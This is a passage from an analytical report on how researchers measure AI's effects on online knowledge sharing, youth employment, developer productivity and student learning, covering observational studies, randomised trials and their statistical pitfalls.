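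Chatbots may also have written some of the later posts, which would hide a fall in human ones. Ibrahim and Zaki ran 274,411 posts through software that estimates how machine-like a text is, calibrated on posts written by four language models. The share of AI-written posts rose by two to three percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities. Hiding a fall of 8.3% would have required a difference of 5.1 points. But for three of the four models, the upper end of the interval was above 5.1 points, so a hidden fall is unlikely but still possible.

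### Which questions left Stack Overflow

A large fall in activity at Stack Overflow due to ChatGPT is easier to believe because the site's mix of questions also changed. If programmers were taking their questions to a chatbot, the easy ones should have disappeared first. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before the launch to 6.7% three years after it, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%.

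Han and colleagues also found that the share of common topics fell while that of rare ones rose, as one would expect if chatbots do best on subjects with plenty of training data. They repeated this part of the analysis for 2019 to 2022 as a placebo test and found no similar shift. Because these results measure shares, they can't show whether the total fell by 14% or 25%.

In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) looked at who was posting. They used segmented regression on one year of records from either side of the launch, with no outside comparison group. After the launch, people who had mostly asked questions asked fewer and answered more, while those who had mostly answered them gave fewer answers.

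Part of this result could come from how Kim and colleagues classified users, which was by their posts in the year before the launch. Someone who posted nine questions and one answer that year may just have had an unusual year, and would probably post a more even mixture the next year, with or without ChatGPT. Classifying users by their posts in the year to November 2021 and then following them for another year would show how large this effect is. It can't explain the whole result, because the habitual askers' answers also became more similar to ChatGPT's.

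### Wikipedia's missing fall

*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2025) compared popular Wikipedia articles with versions written by GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. The study divided 2,206 recently created articles by how closely the model's version resembled the real one. After the launch, new articles that the model could imitate well received about 29,000 fewer views a month, relative to those it imitated badly. They may also have received fewer edits, but that result was inconclusive.

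Views of the articles that ChatGPT imitated well hardly changed, although Lyu and colleagues describe a greater decline in viewing for them. The gap between the two groups opened mainly because views of the other articles rose. Perhaps both groups would have become more popular without ChatGPT, or perhaps something else drew readers to the articles that it imitated badly. Those articles probably include many about events and people from after September 2021, when the model's training data ended, and their popularity depends on the news. With only a year of records from before the launch, it is hard to know how much the gap normally varies.

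### Eleven weeks without the tool in Australia

The petition website Change.org made an AI writing tool available to everyone in the United States, Britain and Canada on 2 October 2023, and in Australia eleven weeks later. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) compared Australia, which did not yet have the tool, with the other three countries over those eleven weeks. They first checked that petitions in the four countries had followed similar trends before the tool existed. They also preregistered their main analysis, recording in advance which outcomes they would examine and how.

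The petitions themselves changed a lot. The median petition grew by 54 words from a starting length of 110, and its reading level rose by about one and a half school grades. Petitions also became more alike, by a measure the researchers added after preregistering. Independent raters thought petitions from people with access to the tool were better written and more persuasive.

Access to the tool did not make readers more likely to respond to petitions. It lowered the share that received at least one comment within 30 days, the study's main outcome, by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3. The tool may have done no harm, but the study rules out a large benefit on this measure. Corpus and colleagues suggest that people who let software write a petition may feel less attached to it and share it less with friends, though they have no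 data on sharing.

People in all four countries could already use ChatGPT, so the study measures what a built-in writing tool adds when a general chatbot is available. It also relies heavily on Australia, which held a national referendum in the second week of the comparison. The referendum could have affected how people there responded to petitions, but adding New Zealand and India as comparison countries gave similar results.

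Corpus and colleagues dropped their simple comparison with Australia for one outcome, the number of people writing petitions, because that number had followed different trends in Australia and the other countries before the launch. They instead used the earlier records to forecast how many people would have written petitions without the tool, and found no clear change.

Their evidence on people who wrote two petitions is weaker. Among people who wrote only the second petition after the tool arrived, the odds of receiving a comment were 25% lower for the second petition than for the first. But the odds also fell by 34% among people who had the tool both times and by an estimated 18% among people who never had it, so the fall may have little to do with AI.

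### A boom that ended before ChatGPT

The dispute over young workers' jobs also depends on what was happening before November 2022. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. From November 2022 to June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

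Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, which counts against any explanation that would apply to everyone in an occupation. The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more young workers losing or leaving their jobs.

But young people's employment in exposed jobs had also been falling relative to other jobs before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. Employment in the most exposed fifth gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed by mid-2020, when the pandemic favoured office work. It lost those 13 points over about 29 months, by November 2022, and has lost another 17 in the 43 months since, so the relative decline was slightly faster before the launch than after it. An analyst who extended the earlier trend would have predicted a further fall of about 19 points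 and concluded that AI had had no effect, as with Reddit's curiosity communities.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply, with good reason, that a decline that merely reversed a pandemic boom should have stopped once employment returned to its old level in late 2022, but this one went on for more than three years. Extending the earlier trend is therefore probably wrong. But this shows only that something new was holding back young workers, and they name remote work and the pandemic's disruption of education as plausible causes alongside AI. They call their findings descriptive rather than causal.

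Three further checks show how uncertain the size of AI's effect is:

- Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cuts the estimated fall since November 2022 from 18 points to 9. If AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, this adjustment removes part of its real effect. If the pandemic left new graduates less well prepared, leaving the adjustment out blames AI for the damage.
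- Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll records but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller figure was not statistically significant. The payroll sample has too many large firms to represent the whole country.
- Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before the launch. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates barely changes the estimate, but the measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and may not suit office jobs.

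Iscenko and Millet (2026), who raised the question of interest rates, called an earlier version of the Stanford finding flawed. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year, so any fall that began earlier in 2022 must have had another cause.

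### France and Canada

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a review by the French Treasury (DG Trésor), notes an apparent slowdown in young people's employment that could be linked to AI. It concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on jobs, because too little time has passed and companies still make only modest use of AI. It adds that the first redundancies attributed to AI are mainly in finance and IT, but that companies sometimes blame AI for job cuts they make for other reasons.

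In Canada, employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of exposure to AI, according to the Statistics Canada study *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026). Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce* reports that growth was weaker for workers aged 15 to 29 than for those aged 30 to 49. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* reports that businesses have hired less since chatbots became available, again regardless of exposure. A second Statistics Canada study, from November 2026, reached a similar conclusion about young people, judging by the headline of MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

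The American findings suggest that AI is reducing opportunities for young people, the Canadian ones suggest that it mostly isn't, and the French review leaves the question open. Any conclusion about AI needs an assumption about what would have happened otherwise:

| Country | Finding | Assumption needed to draw a conclusion about AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Young workers' employment in exposed jobs is 19% lower than if it had kept pace | Without AI, it would have kept pace |
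| France | Young people's employment appears to have slowed | Without AI, it would have continued to grow as fast as before |
| Canada | Employment grew, and hiring fell, regardless of exposure | Without AI, exposed jobs would not have done better than others |

The Canadian assumption is easy to overlook because people tend to question a reported effect more than a reported absence of one. If exposed jobs had been growing faster than others before 2022 and then only kept pace, AI could have done harm that the comparison missed. The Bank of Canada does find that the risk of unemployment has risen since 2019 for people in highly exposed occupations relative to those in less exposed ones, mainly because it has become relatively harder for them to find new jobs after losing one. But a comparison that starts in 2019 includes the whole pandemic, so it can't show how much of the increase came after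 ChatGPT.

Placebo dates are harder to use for jobs than for Reddit posts. The American gap took 43 months to reach its present size, and the payroll records begin in January 2018, only 58 months before the launch. Every 43-month period between those dates includes part of the pandemic, so none shows an ordinary labour market. The monthly US employment survey goes back much further, but it covers too few young workers in each occupation to give precise estimates.

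## What can be measured once almost nobody works without AI?

Payroll records show how many people had jobs before ChatGPT, but few records show how long particular tasks took. Researchers can still measure how long tasks take without AI by running experiments, as long as some people agree to work without it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, has tried this twice with software developers. By the second attempt, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

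### Randomising tasks

Both experiments randomised tasks instead of people. Before starting a task, open-source developers submitted a description of it, and the task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers then recorded how long it took. Each developer was meant to do some tasks with AI and some without, so differences in skill mostly cancelled out and a small group was enough to give a useful answer.

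In the first experiment, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each, in projects they knew well. The tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The developers believed AI had made them faster, and their estimates were about 40 percentage points too favourable.

The second experiment began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part before, and METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

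| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Judging by the intervals, chance alone would rarely produce a change from +19% to −18%. But that change combines the effects of better AI, more practice using it and the absence of six of the original 16 developers. Neither result from the second experiment is statistically significant on its own.

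### Which way the problems push the result

In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) call the new data an unreliable signal of how much AI helps developers. Most of the problems they describe would make AI look less helpful than it is.

| Problem | Likely effect on the estimated time saved |
|---|---|
| More developers refused to do half of their work without AI, so they stayed out | Too low, if they are the ones who gain most |
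| Between 30% and 50% of developers held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI | Too low |
| METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50 | Too low, if it put off keen users of AI most |
| Some developers left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI | Too low, if those tasks would have taken longest |
| Developers worked on other things while an AI agent ran | Could be too low or too high |
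| The quality of the finished work differed with and without AI | Could be too low or too high |

If developers hold back even a few tasks, an experiment can greatly underestimate how much time AI saves. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has two tasks like that and eight others that each take 5 hours by hand and 4.8 with AI. AI would cut the total for all ten from 80 hours to 42.4, a saving of 47%. If the developer submits only the other eight, the experiment will show a saving of 4%.

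That 4% would still be correct for the submitted tasks, because the developer chose them before they were randomly assigned. Unfinished tasks bias the comparison more, because they drop out after assignment and mostly from one group. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

Time spent alongside agents is harder to interpret. A developer might spend 10 minutes writing instructions, fix something unrelated for an hour while the agent works, then spend 15 minutes checking the result. Recording all 85 minutes would make AI look too slow, but recording only the 25 spent on instructions and checking would make it look too fast if switching between the two jobs slowed down both.

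The claim that AI helps most on the missing tasks relies on developers' expectations, which were badly wrong in the first experiment. There is some evidence, though, that these expectations are informative. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. METR's conclusion that AI probably saves more time than the experiment measured is therefore reasonable, but calling the estimate a likely lower bound is a little too confident, given the problems with agents and quality.

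### When the comparison group uses AI too

METR could ask developers not to use AI on particular tasks, but an employer who offers an assistant to half of the staff can rarely keep the other half from using a similar one. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run trials of AI's effect on human performance. Their paper, *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, lists easy access to similar tools among the problems that set these trials apart.

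Suppose a share a of the people offered the assistant use AI, and so does a share c of the comparison group. If AI has the same effect on everyone who uses it, the first group's average outcome changes by a times that effect and the second group's by c times. The trial measures the difference:

observed effect = true effect × (a − c)

The number of people needed grows by a factor of 1/(a − c)². In this example, AI saves its users 20 minutes a day, everyone offered the assistant uses it, and 400 people would be enough if nobody else used it.

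| Comparison group using AI | Measured saving | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 minutes | 400 |
| 25% | 15 minutes | 710 |
| 50% | 10 minutes | 1,600 |
| 75% | 5 minutes | 6,400 |
| 90% | 2 minutes | 40,000 |

The row for 75% is realistic. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Microsoft survey in which three-quarters of knowledge workers already used language models at work. With a = 1 and c = 0.75, the trial needs 16 times as many people, or 44 times as many if only 90% of those offered the assistant use it.

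Evaluators can divide the observed effect by a − c to estimate the effect on users, but this also multiplies the uncertainty. The correction also requires accurate figures for AI use. If 75% of the comparison group use AI but the evaluator believes only 50% do, the corrected effect will be half the true effect. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) therefore ask researchers to monitor who actually uses AI, in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.

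The corrected figure also measures the effect on an unusual group, people who use AI only if their employer provides it. People who would use AI anyway do so in both halves of the trial, so they contribute nothing to the difference. Those who depend on their employer for AI may well gain less from it than those who sought it out.

This dilution appears in real data from June 2026, when a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used it and 8,908 who had used an older model, Opus 4.8. It measured the share of their pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that were accepted within seven days.

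Before the suspension, 82% of the first group's pull requests named Fable 5. That fell to 1% during the suspension and recovered to only 27% afterwards. Average use with access was therefore about 55%, which makes a − c about 0.54. Access raised the acceptance rate by 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of 1.4 to a rise of 4.3. Dividing 1.4 by 0.54 gives 2.6 points, close to Hua's estimate of 2.7 for a pull request that used Fable 5. The interval for Hua's estimate runs from a fall of 2.6 points to a rise of 8.0, nearly twice as wide as the interval for access.

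### Six substitutes and the questions they answer

Researchers who can't find enough people working without AI have several other options, but each measures something different from what a baseline would have measured.

| Method | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Give everyone the same task, with different access to AI | How much does AI help with this task? |
| Pay people to give up AI briefly | What changes for people who are willing to stop at that price? |
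| Take AI away from habitual users for a while | How much do they now depend on it? |
| Study an outage or a ban | What happens when many people lose AI at once, without choosing to? |
| Compare with records from before 2022 | How much has the work changed since then, for any reason? |
| Compare a new model with the previous one | What does the upgrade add? |

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compares two models on a fixed task. Participants were randomly assigned either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to make the same program run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of people using Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Participants could not withhold a task they disliked, and nobody had to work without AI.

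The pilot used a single task with a clear measure of success. Such tasks suit AI agents because they can try many changes and keep those that work. The result doesn't show how much faster a whole research project would go, because nobody knows how much of such a project resembles this task.

Hua's study has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It covers whatever developers chose to work on, and it found no clear gain from a better model, either in the suspension or in five ordinary upgrades. After those upgrades, the acceptance rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). But projects had already accepted about 93% of the Fable 5 users' pull requests before that model came out, so even a perfect model could have raised the rate by only about seven points. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the person who wrote the code nearly always accepted it too.

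Hua's title therefore overstates the result. Developers who upgraded had 2.4% more pull requests accepted per week than those who did not, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more, so a useful gain is possible. The upgraders may also have given the better model harder work, which a count of pull requests would miss.

Researchers will still be able to compare each model with the one before it, since few people object to using last month's model. But they can't multiply a series of such results to get AI's total effect, because each comparison involves different people and tasks, and the series would have to start with a comparison between the earliest model and no AI.

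### Paying people to stop

METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, so that fewer people refuse to work without AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the US to give up AI assistants, 306 for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 assistant websites, and the researchers checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device.

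Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the 14-day group (P = 0.028). That group also reported meeting more people in person, although most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Some described asking family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI. Time spent working did not change significantly, but the researchers did not measure how much work people finished.

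The finding is plausible but tentative. Kelly and colleagues recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, and neither this result nor METR's 19% slowdown would meet it. More people also dropped out of the one-day group, where 74% completed the final survey compared with 86% of the 14-day group. If the dropouts were busy seeing friends, the people who remained would make that group look lonelier than it was. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to allow for dropouts and got similar estimates, but reweighting can't correct for differences they didn't measure.

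Participants also had to accept $40 a week to go without AI, so the study excluded anyone who valued AI at more than that. In METR (2026), a survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR proposes asking people for their price again, with a real chance that they lose access for a month, which would give them a reason to answer carefully. Paying people what they ask would also bring in the heavy users whom a fixed payment excludes, but it could be expensive.

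Among those who responded two weeks after the study ended, the 14-day group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group. If that result holds up, experiments that switch the same person between AI and no AI need long gaps between periods, because the effects of one period carry over into the next.

### Why withdrawal does not recreate the earlier world

When a habitual user loses AI, they do not go back to being the person they were before they had it. In this invented example, an analyst writes the same kind of report at three different times:

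| | Minutes per report |
|---|---|
| Before AI existed | 60 |
| With AI | 40 |
| After three years of use, with AI taken away | 75 |

Suppose an analyst took 60 minutes per report before adopting AI and takes 40 with it, a saving of 20 minutes. If the analyst has lost practice and now needs 75 minutes without AI, a withdrawal experiment would measure a benefit of 35 minutes. If the analyst has instead learned better methods from the AI and now needs 50 minutes without it, the experiment would measure a benefit of only 10 minutes. Without a record of the original 60 minutes, nobody can tell how much the change in the analyst's skills has affected the measured benefit.

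An employer worried about AI outages needs to know that each report will take 35 minutes longer during one. An employer who wants to know whether adopting AI was worthwhile needs the 20-minute figure.

Oh and colleagues saw several ways in which habits affect such experiments. They asked ten heavy users in South Korea to go without language models for four working days. Ten people are too few to estimate the size of any effect, but their diaries show what a stopwatch could miss:

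- Some put off work until AI was available again. Output during a short withdrawal would then fall by more than it would if AI were gone for good, because people could not postpone the work forever.
- Some accepted lower standards. One stopped polishing emails written in English, so the time per email could stay the same while the quality fell.
- Some had lost skills or never learned them. One student would not have joined the study if a coding assignment had been due that week, which is the same kind of selection that METR met.

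Working conditions have also changed. A person who works without AI still has colleagues who have it and managers who set deadlines with it in mind. Fewer programmers ask and answer questions on Stack Overflow, so a developer without AI has less human help than in 2021.

Bans and outages avoid the problem of studying only volunteers, because the people affected did not choose to take part. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), Kreitmeir and Raschky used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in April 2023 to study programmers. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that they found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian users' work on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Less experienced users did better during the ban.

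That ban came only about four months after ChatGPT's launch, when people had had little time to lose old skills, so it probably recreated the conditions before ChatGPT more closely than a ban would now. But many of the programmers may not have been using ChatGPT yet. If only a fifth of them were, the average effect across all the programmers would be a fifth of the effect on users, and detecting it would take 25 times as many people as if everyone had been using it. The lack of a significant change is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT made no difference to its users.

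### Old records and old memories

Records from before 2022 describe people who had never used a chatbot, which experiments on today's users cannot do. These records are most useful when they measure the outcome of interest directly. Code archives, for example, show what programmers produced and when, but seldom how many hours they spent on it. Other things also changed in the years between the old records and the new, so differences between them may not be due to AI alone.

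Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this kind of comparison to estimate how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. The company had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa concludes that coding agents more than doubled what a researcher there can achieve, assuming a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. Others at METR disagree with this analysis. If AI writes longer code for the same job, the estimate is too high. But ChatGPT was already available for two years of the baseline period, and any help it gave then would make the estimate too low.

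METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on much richer internal records. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speed ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't easily judge which figure is best, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

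Where no records exist, researchers have to ask people to imagine working without AI. In METR's survey, the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an attractive dashboard that their project barely needs. METR has also analysed 5,305 transcripts of its staff's sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent, to put an upper limit on the gains.

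The survey answers are probably too high. METR's staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the first experiment, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase.

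## How could a general-purpose assistant be launched so that its effects can be measured?

Schools, offices and public services are still introducing general-purpose assistants, and each introduction is another chance to record a baseline. Evaluators can reuse much of what works for a sepsis alert, but an assistant differs from an alert in four ways:

| Difference from a hospital alert | Problem | Response |
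|---|---|---|
| People use it for almost anything | No single outcome captures its effect | Choose a few outcomes and harms before the launch |
| Free alternatives exist | People without the official assistant use another one | Randomise encouragement or training, and measure everyone's use of AI |
| Suppliers change the model often | The result may mix the effects of several versions | Log who had which version on which day |
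| Its effects reach people who don't use it | The comparison group changes too | Randomise whole schools, firms or regions |

If evaluators test 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level, a tool that does nothing will appear to have at least one effect in about 64% of trials. They can avoid this by naming one or two main outcomes and a few harms in a public registry before the launch. They should still record other outcomes, because nobody can predict everything people will do with an assistant, but they need a second trial to confirm any surprise among those.

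The main outcome also has to mean the same thing for people with and without AI. Homework marks don't, because a chatbot can write the homework. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) instead used exams that students mostly sat on paper under supervision. With past results as the baseline, scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations more in classes with AI tools designed by their instructors than in control classes (interval 0.06 to 0.59).

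### Encouraging people to use it

When anyone can open a chatbot, evaluators can't control who uses AI, but they can influence how many people do. In a randomised encouragement design, they pick people at random to receive training, reminders or a free subscription, and everyone can still choose whether to use AI.

Suppose 60% of the staff who were encouraged to use an assistant do so, compared with 40% of the others, and the encouraged group's reports take two minutes less on average. This two-minute difference is the intention-to-treat effect of the encouragement. Dividing it by the 20-point gap in use gives an average saving of 10 minutes per report for people who used the assistant because they were encouraged to.

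The second figure relies on the assumption that the encouragement affects reports only by getting people to use AI. A training course that also teaches staff to plan a report would violate this assumption, because it would help people who never open the assistant. The two-minute figure would still correctly measure the effect of the course.

Evaluators can also randomise how people use AI. According to the survey *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Franco and colleagues gave 572 students at the University of Nottingham a short lesson in Esperanto. One group could only browse the web, another could use ChatGPT freely, and a third had ChatGPT plus brief written advice on using it to learn. Comparing the last two groups isolates the effect of the advice without withholding AI from anyone in either group.

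### Effects on people who don't use it

An assistant can help or harm people who never use it, which researchers call spillovers. A student may explain to a classmate what a chatbot taught them, or an applicant may lose a job to someone whose chatbot wrote a better cover letter. Randomising whole groups keeps many spillovers inside the group, where they count towards the result, but does not show how large they are.

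Varying the share of people who receive the assistant can show its effects. In this invented example, job centres in 90 towns test an assistant that helps jobseekers with applications. Each town's job centre is randomly assigned to offer it to none, half or all of its jobseekers. The figures are the shares of jobseekers who find work within three months.

| Jobseekers offered the assistant | Among those offered it | Among those not offered it | Whole town |
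|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 30% |
| Half | 36% | 24% | 30% |
| All | 30% | – | 30% |

A trial run only in the towns in the middle row would show a gain of 12 percentage points, but half of that gap exists because the assistant harmed people who didn't have it. They did six points worse than people in towns where nobody had it. The assistant created no jobs and only changed who got them. Comparing the first and last rows would correctly show no overall effect, but would miss the harm that a partial launch does to the people left out.

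A holdout group is a set of people or places deliberately left without the assistant after most others have it. Without one, the comparison ends once everyone gets access, so nobody can tell whether an early benefit lasts or whether a harm appears only after a year of use. People in the holdout group can still use free chatbots, so researchers can use the comparison to measure what the official assistant adds to those chatbots, but not the total effect of AI.

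### Twelve schools in Sierra Leone

Google and Fab AI, an education organisation, have shown that a trial of an assistant can be quick. Their *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes how they tested Guided Learning, a Gemini feature that leads students towards an answer by asking questions. The trial enrolled 1,763 students from 48 mathematics classes in 12 junior secondary schools. Within each school and year group, they randomly assigned about half of the classes to use Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. The other classes continued as usual.

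*Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning on Students' Mathematics* (Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga, 2025), a trial registration, named mathematics scores as the single main outcome before the trial started. An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests for the start and end of the trial and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini.

Students in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.488. A gain of that size would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The estimate is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes students in those classes who hardly used Gemini.

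The trial was less precise than planned. Khawar and colleagues expected it to detect an effect of 0.257, but the width of the final confidence interval implies that it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.33 or larger. An estimate had to exceed roughly 0.23 to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.15, for example, any significant estimate would exaggerate it.

*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), Google's announcement of the result, equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. The figure looks large mainly because students in low- and middle-income countries typically gain only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year. By the same conversion, the confidence interval runs from about two months to three years. Half of the test questions covered topics taught during the trial, which probably made the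 gain larger than it would have been on a general mathematics test.

The announcement gives an even higher figure, 1.8 to 2.5 years, for students who reached the target of 12 hours with Gemini. This figure comes from dividing the main effect by the share of students who reached the target (69%), which gives about 0.38 standard deviations. The calculation assumes that students who did less than 12 hours gained nothing. Yet Google and Fab AI also estimate a gain of 0.016 per hour of use, or only 0.19 for 12 hours.

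Three features of the design affect what the result means:

- Students in the Gemini classes also had tablets or computers, worked in pairs and followed a four-part lesson plan, and each school had a monitor to fix technical problems. The trial measured all of this together. A control group that used tablets with ordinary mathematics software would have helped to isolate Gemini's contribution.
- Many teachers taught both kinds of class. Google and Fab AI argue that spillovers would only make the benefit look smaller, which is right if teachers took good ideas from the Gemini classes to the others. But a teacher who spent more time preparing the Gemini lessons might have had less for the other classes, and that would make the benefit look larger.
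- Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with 3.0 Pro on 18 November, six weeks into the nine-week period over which schools ran their lessons. The researchers know exactly when each version was in use, but they tested students only at the start and the end, so they can't say whether the newer model taught better. A short test in mid-November would have given them some idea.

With baseline scores, the trial could also show that students who began with better mathematics skills gained more. The effect grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation of initial skill, so if the average student gained 0.258, a student one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06. An end-of-term test alone could have shown the average gain but not this widening gap.

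Google and Fab AI registered the trial in September 2025, finished it in December and published the report in May 2026. A similar trial of science teaching in India was under way in August 2026, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning on Students’ Science* (2026).

### Estonia's 154 schools

Estonia's AI Leap programme gave an assistant to all 154 of the country's upper secondary schools, covering about 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers, according to Apolitical, a website for public servants. The app uses OpenAI's technology but asks students questions before it helps them. Between 64% and 90% of students were already using commercial tools such as ChatGPT for schoolwork.

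The 90% comes from a survey in early 2024, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026). The programme therefore started too late to record how students learned without AI. It can still find out whether its own app helps students learn better than the chatbots they would otherwise use.

The University of Tartu is running a large randomised trial of the app with Stanford University and OpenAI. The trial combines students' chat logs with standardised tests and tracks changes in motivation, persistence and how students plan their own study. Neither Apolitical nor OpenAI specifies what the groups are, or whether students, classes or schools are randomised. Apolitical expected findings by the end of 2026. Kuulutaja's *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta* (2026), a newspaper report from 20 November, quotes Jaan Aru, who leads the impact study, but gives no results.

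The app became available to all the students in late January 2026. After that, a trial could still compare different versions of the app or different levels of encouragement to use it, but comparing students with and without access would require withholding it from some of them. Estonia chose national coverage to give every student the same access. It could have achieved that coverage a term later by opening the app to a random half of schools in January and the rest in September. Students in the waiting schools would have kept the chatbots they already used.

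Encouraging a random half of students to use the app would work now, but it needs a lot of students. By March 2026, 7,700 students had activated an account and just under half of those used it each week, or a little under 20% of all students. Suppose encouragement raised weekly use in the encouraged half from 20% to 40%, and the app improved the scores of the students who started using it as a result by 0.2 standard deviations. The average difference between the halves would be 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04 standard deviations. Detecting it would take about 16 ÷ 0.04², or 10,000 students in each half, so the trial would need every student in the programme. A baseline test with a correlation of 0.7 with the final one would roughly halve the number of students needed. Randomising whole schools instead of individual students would increase that number many times over.

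According to Kuulutaja, some students dislike the app because it asks too many questions, and they turn to other apps that answer at once. The programme's head, Ivo Visak, expects research to lead to changes in the app, so the trial will probably have to deal with several versions too.

The programme also asked about harms rather late. The University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics began a risk assessment on 22 January 2026, around the time that students got the app, and finished it in June. AI Leap lists the 12 risks it identified. Schools could have turned several of them into baseline measurements before the launch:

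| Risk | What schools could have recorded |
|---|---|
| Weaker relationships between teachers and students | How often students ask a teacher for help |
| Less honest work | The gap between marks for homework and marks in supervised exams |
| More work for teachers | Hours spent on preparation and marking |
| Less contact with other people | How often students study together |

Estonia has another opportunity to measure the app's effects in its basic schools, which teach younger pupils. These schools joined AI Leap in September 2026, but their pupils do not have the app yet, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026). Visak says that these pupils already use AI on a massive scale, so a baseline would again describe pupils who have chatbots. But the programme could still test all the pupils now and choose at random which schools receive the app first.

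### A developer that measures its own product

OpenAI is building a set of tools for studies like the Estonian one. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes this Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which it developed with the University of Tartu and Stanford's SCALE Initiative. It has five parts:

1. Written instructions change how the model teaches.
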